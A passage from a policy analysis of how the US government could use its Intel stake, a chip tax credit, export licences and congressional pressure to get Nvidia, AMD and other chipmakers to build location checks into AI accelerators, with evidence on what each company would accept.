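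None of the public announcements mentions a governance feature as a condition. Such a condition would make no sense for most of these companies, since a magnet maker, for example, can't control where GPUs go. The clearest exception is Extropic, which could get up to $75 million for a new kind of processor for AI and other calculations that would use far less energy. Commerce hasn't made the final award yet, so it could still require the processor to support attestation. Extropic could use Caliptra's free designs, and adding a root of trust while the chip is still in development is much cheaper than adding one later. The same term would suit any start-up that takes public money to design an AI chip, and it would cost almost nothing, though it would affect very few chips at first.

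### What a passive shareholder can ask for

As a shareholder, the government has little formal power over Intel. It has no board seat, and Intel told investors that the government has no "governance or information rights", so it has no right as a shareholder to ask where Intel's accelerators have gone. Lutnick said the government didn't intend to meddle in the business. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that the president was giving Intel billions and "asking for nothing in return".

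The government can informally ask a lot of Intel, but its shareholding has little to do with that. Shortly before the deal, the president called Intel's chief executive conflicted and unfit for the job. In its filing, Intel warns investors about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. BIS could put the same pressure on Nvidia, in which the government has announced no stake.

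Selling the shares isn't much of a threat either. Commerce has been free to sell most of them since late August 2026, but only through broad public offerings, and a large sale would lower the price of its remaining shares.

A government that wanted influence over chip features could negotiate for a "golden share" like the one the US government received in US Steel in 2025, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in a chipmaker could require the government's consent before the company removed attestation or a location check from its firmware. This would make it harder for the company to quietly abandon a feature, but it wouldn't help get one built.

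The main problem with using a government shareholding to get a location check added would be distrust among foreign buyers, which may be greater per chip than with any other lever. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it has warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could bring extra regulation in other countries. A foreign government that already worried about American tracking would worry more if the US government owned part of the chipmaker.

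The share agreement also carries some legal risk. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, has said that the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in Intel. Intel warns that a court or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised. Any feature that depended on the agreement could then be lost too.

### When the regulator profits from sales

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also includes BIS, which decides where Intel can sell its chips. Fortune calculated that the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion on the day of the announcement. At that day's price, the full holding was worth about $10.7 billion. If a strict export rule lowered Intel's share price by 5%, the holding would lose about $540 million, more than the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027.

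BIS officials wouldn't lose any of that money themselves, and AI accelerators are a small part of Intel's business, so the effect on any one licence is probably slight. The political temptation is larger, because an administration that has promised taxpayers a profit won't want to announce a rule that hurts the share price. It might also favour Intel over AMD. The conflict of interest is small in enforcement, because if BIS fined Intel $600 million, the government would lose only about a tenth of that through its shares.

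TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* compares the stake with the agreements under which Nvidia and AMD pay the government part of their AI chip revenue from China. Those payments create a more direct conflict of interest than the stake does, because they rise with every sale that BIS approves. They give the government the same reason as the chipmaker to avoid features that deter buyers.

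Moving the shares from Commerce to the Treasury would help a little, because the department that grants licences would no longer own part of a company that applies for them. The Commerce Secretary would still answer to the same president, though. Publishing the reasons for licence decisions on Intel's chips would probably help more.

Shares can also lose value. According to OPB, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors in the 2008 crisis and lost about $10 billion when it sold its stake.

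### The tax credit that expires on 31 December

The most promising public money is the Section 48D tax credit, which gives companies back part of what they invest in chip factories and chipmaking equipment in the United States. The CHIPS Act set the credit at 25%, and Congress raised it to 35% for property that goes into use after 2025 (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). A company that spends $10 billion on a factory gets $3.5 billion, more than most companies received in grants. To qualify, it has to start construction by the end of 2026.

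In May 2026 SEMI, a trade association for the chip supply chain, and 23 of its members asked Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories by several years. Intel, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix signed the letter, but Nvidia and AMD, which don't have factories, did not.

The same month, the SIA and 17 other business groups asked Congress to extend the credit and widen it to chip design and research (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). By the summer, SEMI was also asking for the credit to cover design. A design credit would send public money to companies like Nvidia and AMD, so Congress could reasonably ask for something in return.

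If the credit covered 35% of design spending, the large exporter in the example would get $700 million a year for $2 billion of qualifying work. If Congress gave the credit only to companies whose accelerators had the feature, building it would cost the exporter $280 million, including profit from lost buyers, and leave it $420 million ahead. The credit would exceed the cost of the feature for any company of that size that spent more than $800 million a year on qualifying design. An exporter of 20,000 chips would need to spend about $156 million, which is a lot for a company that small.

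The condition could work like this:

1. Congress defines the covered products as AI accelerators above the export control thresholds, so that a company designing car chips isn't affected.
2. NIST names the feature and approves laboratories to test for it, since tax officials can't judge firmware.
3. The company files the laboratory's certificate with its tax return. If the laboratory has a long queue, the company can claim the credit first and repay it if the chip fails.
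4. If the company drops the feature within five years, it repays the credit.

The last step has a precedent in current law. A company that claims the existing credit and then substantially expands its chipmaking in China within ten years must repay it.

The certificate should show that the chip can answer a signed location request, but not require every customer to turn this feature on. That would limit lost sales in countries that don't require the check. Start-ups with no taxable profit would need to receive the credit in cash, as companies can under current rules.

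The obvious objection is that the government would pay one company $700 million a year for something that costs $70 million to build, mostly to reward design work that the company would have done anyway. Nvidia's profits make this especially hard to justify. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes even the existing credit and calls its expiry the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI boom. Creating a design credit just to get a location check would be foolish, but if Congress is going to create one anyway, making the check a condition would add almost nothing to the cost.

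A smaller version would offer the ordinary rate to everyone and a bonus for verified chips. In the example, a bonus of ten percentage points is worth $200 million, which would cover the cost of the feature and a loss of about 0.6% of sales. If the loss were the usual 1%, the bonus would have to be 14 points.

For now, though, Congress seems more likely to extend the credit than to widen it to design. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee backed an extension in August. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced S. 5809, which would extend the credit for five years (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, on the South Korean news site iNews24). The bill was with the Finance Committee on 27 November. Other bills would add chipmaking materials or factories in space. As Leddy and 박 describe them, none of these bills would cover design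 or mention a governance feature.

A plain extension would still give Congress leverage, because it could ask foundries for the chip count and serial numbers in return for 35% of the cost of a factory. If the credit lapses instead, the bills will expire with this Congress in early January, and the industry will have to ask the next Congress to revive the credit. Either way, the condition should go into the first version that passes, because a company that already has the credit would treat a later condition as a tax rise and lobby against it.

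## Judging what chipmakers would accept

Chipmakers will lobby over almost any of these levers, so a policymaker has to work out which objections they would drop and which they would press for years. A company's statements are a poor guide. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Nvidia denied that there was evidence of smuggling, condemned built-in controls, released software that can locate its chips, lobbied against chip legislation, and then told some customers they would have to use the software.

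### Weighing a signal

A signal is informative if it would be costly for a company that didn't mean it. By that test, the usual kinds run from weakest to strongest:

1. Trade association statements cost each member nothing. An association also has to keep its most reluctant members happy, so it may oppose a rule that its largest member could live with.
2. Private remarks can be more candid, because customers and investors won't hear them. But the company can deny them later, and the listener may have heard what they hoped to hear.
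3. Public testimony exposes an executive to prosecution for false statements of fact. It does much less to make promises reliable, since nobody can prosecute a vague offer to work with Congress.
4. Shipped products show that the company spent money and that the function works. If the product is optional, they don't show how the customers who ignored it would react to a requirement.
5. Terms imposed on customers put sales at risk, so a company has a reason not to impose them lightly.

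Blog posts and press releases belong somewhere between private remarks and testimony.

The company's interests matter as well. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a chipmaker would accept a compulsory location check, and then sees a signal. If a willing company would send that signal with probability *a*, and an unwilling one with probability *r*, the official's new estimate is:

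chance that the company would accept = *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

The probabilities in this table are only illustrative.

| Signal | *a* | *r* | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its trade association objects to the check | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| It makes some customers run a check, in ordinary times | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| It does the same while Congress is investigating it | 80% | 40% | 67% |

A trade association's objection to a rule hardly changes the estimate of what a chipmaker would accept, because associations object to most new rules. A chipmaker's decision to impose a check on its customers changes the estimate a lot, but only about half as much if the company is also trying to placate Congress.

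### What Nvidia rejected in August 2025

In early August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, the company published a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips had no hidden access and no remote off switch, and that adding either would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He did not object to monitoring software that runs with the owner's knowledge and consent.

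The post suited Nvidia, which wanted to calm Chinese buyers and discourage Congress. It also didn't rule out a location check, because a check that the owner knows about and that can't switch the chip off is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Chip Security Act didn't require kill switches either, so Nvidia's position was closer to that of the bill's sponsors than it sounded, though Nvidia didn't acknowledge this.

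Operating licences, however, are the kind of control Reber rejected. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted a law of this kind, which would stop chips from booting without a proper export licence.

### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence four months later. Piecing together the descriptions by Martin, EconoTimes and Nvidia, it works roughly like this:

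1. The operator installs the free software on its servers. The code is open source, so the operator's own engineers can read it.
2. The software reports the health of each GPU to a service that Nvidia manages.
3. A cryptographic check tests the GPU's integrity.
4. The software uses data from the server, and the delay in its communications, to assess where the chip is.
5. The operator sees its whole fleet in one view and can use the records in a BIS audit.

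A chip that passes the integrity check is very probably a real Nvidia GPU. How much Fleet Intelligence proves about location depends on whether the chip itself signs the message that the software times. Suppose an operator keeps a server in Kuala Lumpur but has moved its GPUs to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. If the GPU has to sign the timed reply, forwarding the message to Shenzhen and back adds at least 25 milliseconds, which should reveal the move. If the software times only the server's connection, the server in Kuala Lumpur can answer promptly while the GPU signs its untimed integrity report in Shenzhen. Anyone who wants to use Fleet Intelligence for enforcement needs to know which reply it times.

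The tool also provides no information about chips that were never enrolled, and it still covers only about 100,000 GPUs worldwide. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia hardware worth as much as about 150,000 chips at $30,000 each. Enrolment records become much more useful when compared with sales records. If a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 9,400, BIS could ask about the other 600.

Nvidia's optional product shows that the company can do at least part of the job and doesn't mind customers knowing it, but it doesn't show enthusiasm for catching smugglers. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the software could prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly and called the diversion that governments and the media had found "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has. That description is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions.

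### Foster's account

On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview with Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsors the Chip Security Act. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's reaction to the technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

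The only source for this account is Foster, who has a stake in the bill. He had told Reuters 18 months earlier that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, so he may have been inclined to hear agreement. But he is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer, and the independent experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 shared his view. The remark also went against Nvidia's interest, since it undercut the claim by Nvidia's trade association that the requirement might be infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

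A chipmaker may not want to build a feature even if it can. Foster said he didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting tracking voluntarily, which is what a policy designer would most want to know. His account weakens the engineering objection but doesn't address Nvidia's worry about customers.

Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a valid operating licence before they could connect. Nvidia would presumably find that much worse than a location check. It may accept the Chip Security Act more readily if it thinks the alternative is Foster's bill, though it has given no public sign of this.

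### The terms for foreign neoclouds

On 30 November, Nvidia announced terms for foreign neoclouds that require Fleet Intelligence, which had previously been optional. This is the strongest kind of signal of what a chipmaker would accept, though some caveats weaken it.

Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The customer therefore runs the check and shows the records to BIS. Nvidia didn't offer to let BIS query the chips directly or to put a location check in the standard firmware of every GPU. Its largest customers, the American cloud companies, don't have to do anything.

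The requirement may also cost Nvidia very little. In the worked example, suppose foreign neoclouds buy 100,000 of the 1 million exported chips and the new terms eliminate one in twenty of those orders. In a normal market, Nvidia loses 5,000 × $21,000 = $105 million. In a shortage, it sells the 5,000 chips to someone else and loses almost nothing. A chipmaker's willingness to impose terms during a shortage therefore doesn't show that it would do so when it needs the business.

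Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer position, which will report to the chief executive and the board. This step and its promises on site visits and remote access all concern staff and procedures, and Nvidia could keep these commitments without changing its chips.

### Huang's testimony

By the time he testified, Huang had reversed his public position on smuggling. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He said the leaks happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia sells to the companies that build computers. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*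 adds that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers weren't sending chips to China.

The admission may have legal effects. A company whose chief executive has told Congress that smuggling happens will find it harder to explain why it ignored a red flag, although general awareness of smuggling isn't knowledge that a particular buyer will divert its chips.

Huang was more guarded about the remedy. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, under questioning, he said not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the tool. This is the clearest evidence so far that Nvidia expects location checks to lose it some sales outside China. Huang didn't name the countries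 or estimate the losses, and he had an interest in making the costs sound real. If he is right, that would also explain why Nvidia started with neoclouds, which have less bargaining power than governments.

Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power to customers who might be linked to China's military. Huang said that knowing who the end users are is "a real problem", because they aren't Nvidia's customers. Workload verification is the governance feature that would address this most directly, but neither his written statement nor the November announcement offered it.

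### From fighting the GAIN AI Act to "confidence in Congress"

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, was proposed in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. It would have required BIS to presume that it should deny an export licence for these chips unless the exporter could certify that no American buyer was waiting for them. The Senate included the act in its version of that year's defence bill.

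John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked congressional leaders to drop the bill. Neuffer (2025) argued that nobody could honestly make the certification, because any American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest. Chips take months to make, so an ordinary production queue might count as a backlog. Exporters would also have had to publish confidential information about prices and customers. He wrote that the bill would have extended controls to more than 140 new countries and to chips for games consoles, and that foreign customers might have turned to suppliers that seemed more reliable.

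Some of these objections are good, especially the one to giving any American buyer an open-ended veto. The act would also have made licences less useful for encouraging governance features, because BIS couldn't credibly promise a chipmaker more export sales in return for a location check if any American company could block those sales.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final bill. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She didn't name the act in that passage but presumably meant it, perhaps among others.

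Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House and senior Commerce officials to remove or soften chip provisions in the new defence bill, according to a Politico report of 29 September cited in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They were targeting the AI OVERWATCH Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act. Both companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development and shut American industry out of a large market.

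Two months later, Nvidia declared its "confidence in Congress" to set appropriate limits, including which chips can go to countries of concern and how many. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters called the wider compliance overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia, however, said it had always supported giving American and allied customers "first and best access".

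The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia now publicly accepts that Congress may limit its sales, which is roughly the subject of the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, but it hasn't said what limit it would consider appropriate. The one law it asked for would write the remote access rules into statute. When the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he hoped for "full throated" support for some of the coming bills, Huang's written statement was already on record and endorsed none of them. In it, he said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply, which the law already requires.

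None of this lobbying shows that Nvidia would fight a location check. The GAIN AI Act is about who gets chips first, and the AI OVERWATCH Act is mostly about which chips can go to China. Only the proposed changes to the Chip Security Act concern governance features, and Mills doesn't describe those changes.

### How much of this is the scandal?

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later. He spent more than 11 hours in a closed interview with House members on 1 December, the day after Nvidia announced its new terms, and testified to the Senate two days after that.

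Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence almost a year before the scandal, so the scandal can't have prompted it. But the requirement to use the software, the new compliance jobs and the warm words about Congress all came within three weeks of the resignation. BIS's remote access rule arrived in the same three weeks, so the scandal may not be the only cause. Still, Nvidia went from playing down smuggling in October to fighting it with compulsory software at the end of November, and the timing makes political pressure the most likely reason.

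Some of the pressure could fade quickly. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. During the hearing, President Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. The Senate seems less likely to lose interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Banking Committee on 17 December, and some senators want to subpoena Nvidia's board.

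The software will probably last, since it is finished and customers use it. The neocloud requirement is less likely to last, because Nvidia can narrow it, delay it or enforce it loosely without telling anyone, and will have more reason to do so once chips are plentiful again. The rule against self-blinding makes it harder for Nvidia to back out, because it would struggle to explain why it had dropped checks already in place.

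A government shouldn't rely on that alone. BIS could write the requirement into the final version of its remote access rule while Nvidia is publicly committed to it. Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the answers would fix the main defect of Foster's account, which is that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Four questions would help most:

- Does the GPU itself sign the message that Fleet Intelligence times?
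- Would Nvidia put that check in the standard firmware of every data-centre GPU, switched off where no rule requires it?
- Would it accept landmark servers run by BIS or an independent contractor?
- What happens to a neocloud that refuses the software, or whose chips stop reporting?

Nvidia's behaviour over the next year will provide more evidence of what it would accept. If Fleet Intelligence still covers about 100,000 GPUs next summer, the requirement probably isn't working. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will have to choose between location checks and audits, and Nvidia's comments on that choice will be better evidence than anything it said in December.

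### AMD, Intel and the cloud companies

The evidence on AMD is the Politico report that it lobbied alongside Nvidia. That suggests AMD wants to keep selling to China, but it is little evidence of whether AMD would build a location check. AMD also helped develop Caliptra, which suggests it is comfortable with attestation, a feature its customers want anyway.

Intel's view of location checks is unclear. Intel and AMD both belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but the association's letters don't show what any one member would do. Because the US government is a shareholder, Intel may be unusually worried about a feature that foreign buyers associate with Washington, but that is a guess from its circumstances.

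Silence from AMD or Intel shouldn't count as opposition or consent. Nvidia attracts most of the political attention, so its rivals can stay quiet whatever they think. That makes *a* and *r* about equal in the earlier formula, so the estimate stays at 50%. Officials would learn more by asking them for cost estimates.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches. If so, a cloud company that designs its own chips built location tracking without any policy lever, because it wanted to protect chips it owned. But Google keeps the results to itself, and it may be less willing to share them with BIS or to track TPUs that belong to outside customers.

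Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, and their positions are as unclear as Intel's. They might have to meet the same rule as Nvidia if they export their own chips, and they would probably prefer a rule that lets them certify their own inventories.

### Levers and signals

In this table, "accepted" means that a company has adopted or asked for something without being legally required to. "Tolerated" means that it has complied, or offered to help, without asking for the rule. "Opposed" includes opposition through a trade association. "No evidence" implies neither acceptance nor opposition. The ratings are inferences from the statements or actions in the last column. Intel has no column because it would get "no evidence" in nearly every row.

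| Lever | Nvidia | AMD | Evidence and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions that cost money | Tolerated | Tolerated | Both pay the government part of their AI chip revenue from China, as TechRepublic reported |
| Location check as a licence condition | Tolerated | No evidence | Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits and requires it of foreign neoclouds |
| Remote access rules | Accepted | No evidence | Nvidia is applying them worldwide and wants Congress to put them in statute |
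| Chip features as a condition of large foreign deals | No evidence | No evidence | The Commerce Department's published terms bind buyers, not chips |
| Shared attestation standards | Accepted | Accepted | Both helped to develop Caliptra, according to CHIPS Alliance |
| Chip Security Act | Opposed, but privately called feasible | Opposed | Association's objections and Foster's account in Bot Mutiny; lobbying over changes to the act in Mills |
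| AI OVERWATCH Act | Opposed | Opposed | Lobbying in Mills |
| American buyers first (GAIN AI Act) | Opposed in 2025 | Opposed in 2025, through its association | Letter by Neuffer; Warren on Huang's lobbying in Decoding Fox News |
| Operating licences and kill switches | Opposed | No evidence | Nvidia's August 2025 blog post |
| Federal purchasing rules on key protection | Accepted | No evidence | The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate, announced by Corsec |
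| Verified chips in large data centres | No evidence | No evidence | No government has yet adopted such a rule |
| Fines and safe harbours | No evidence | No evidence | Huang promised to cooperate with inquiries, which isn't a view on either |
| Public money tied to a feature | No evidence | No evidence | Their association wants a tax credit for chip design, but nobody has offered one with this condition |
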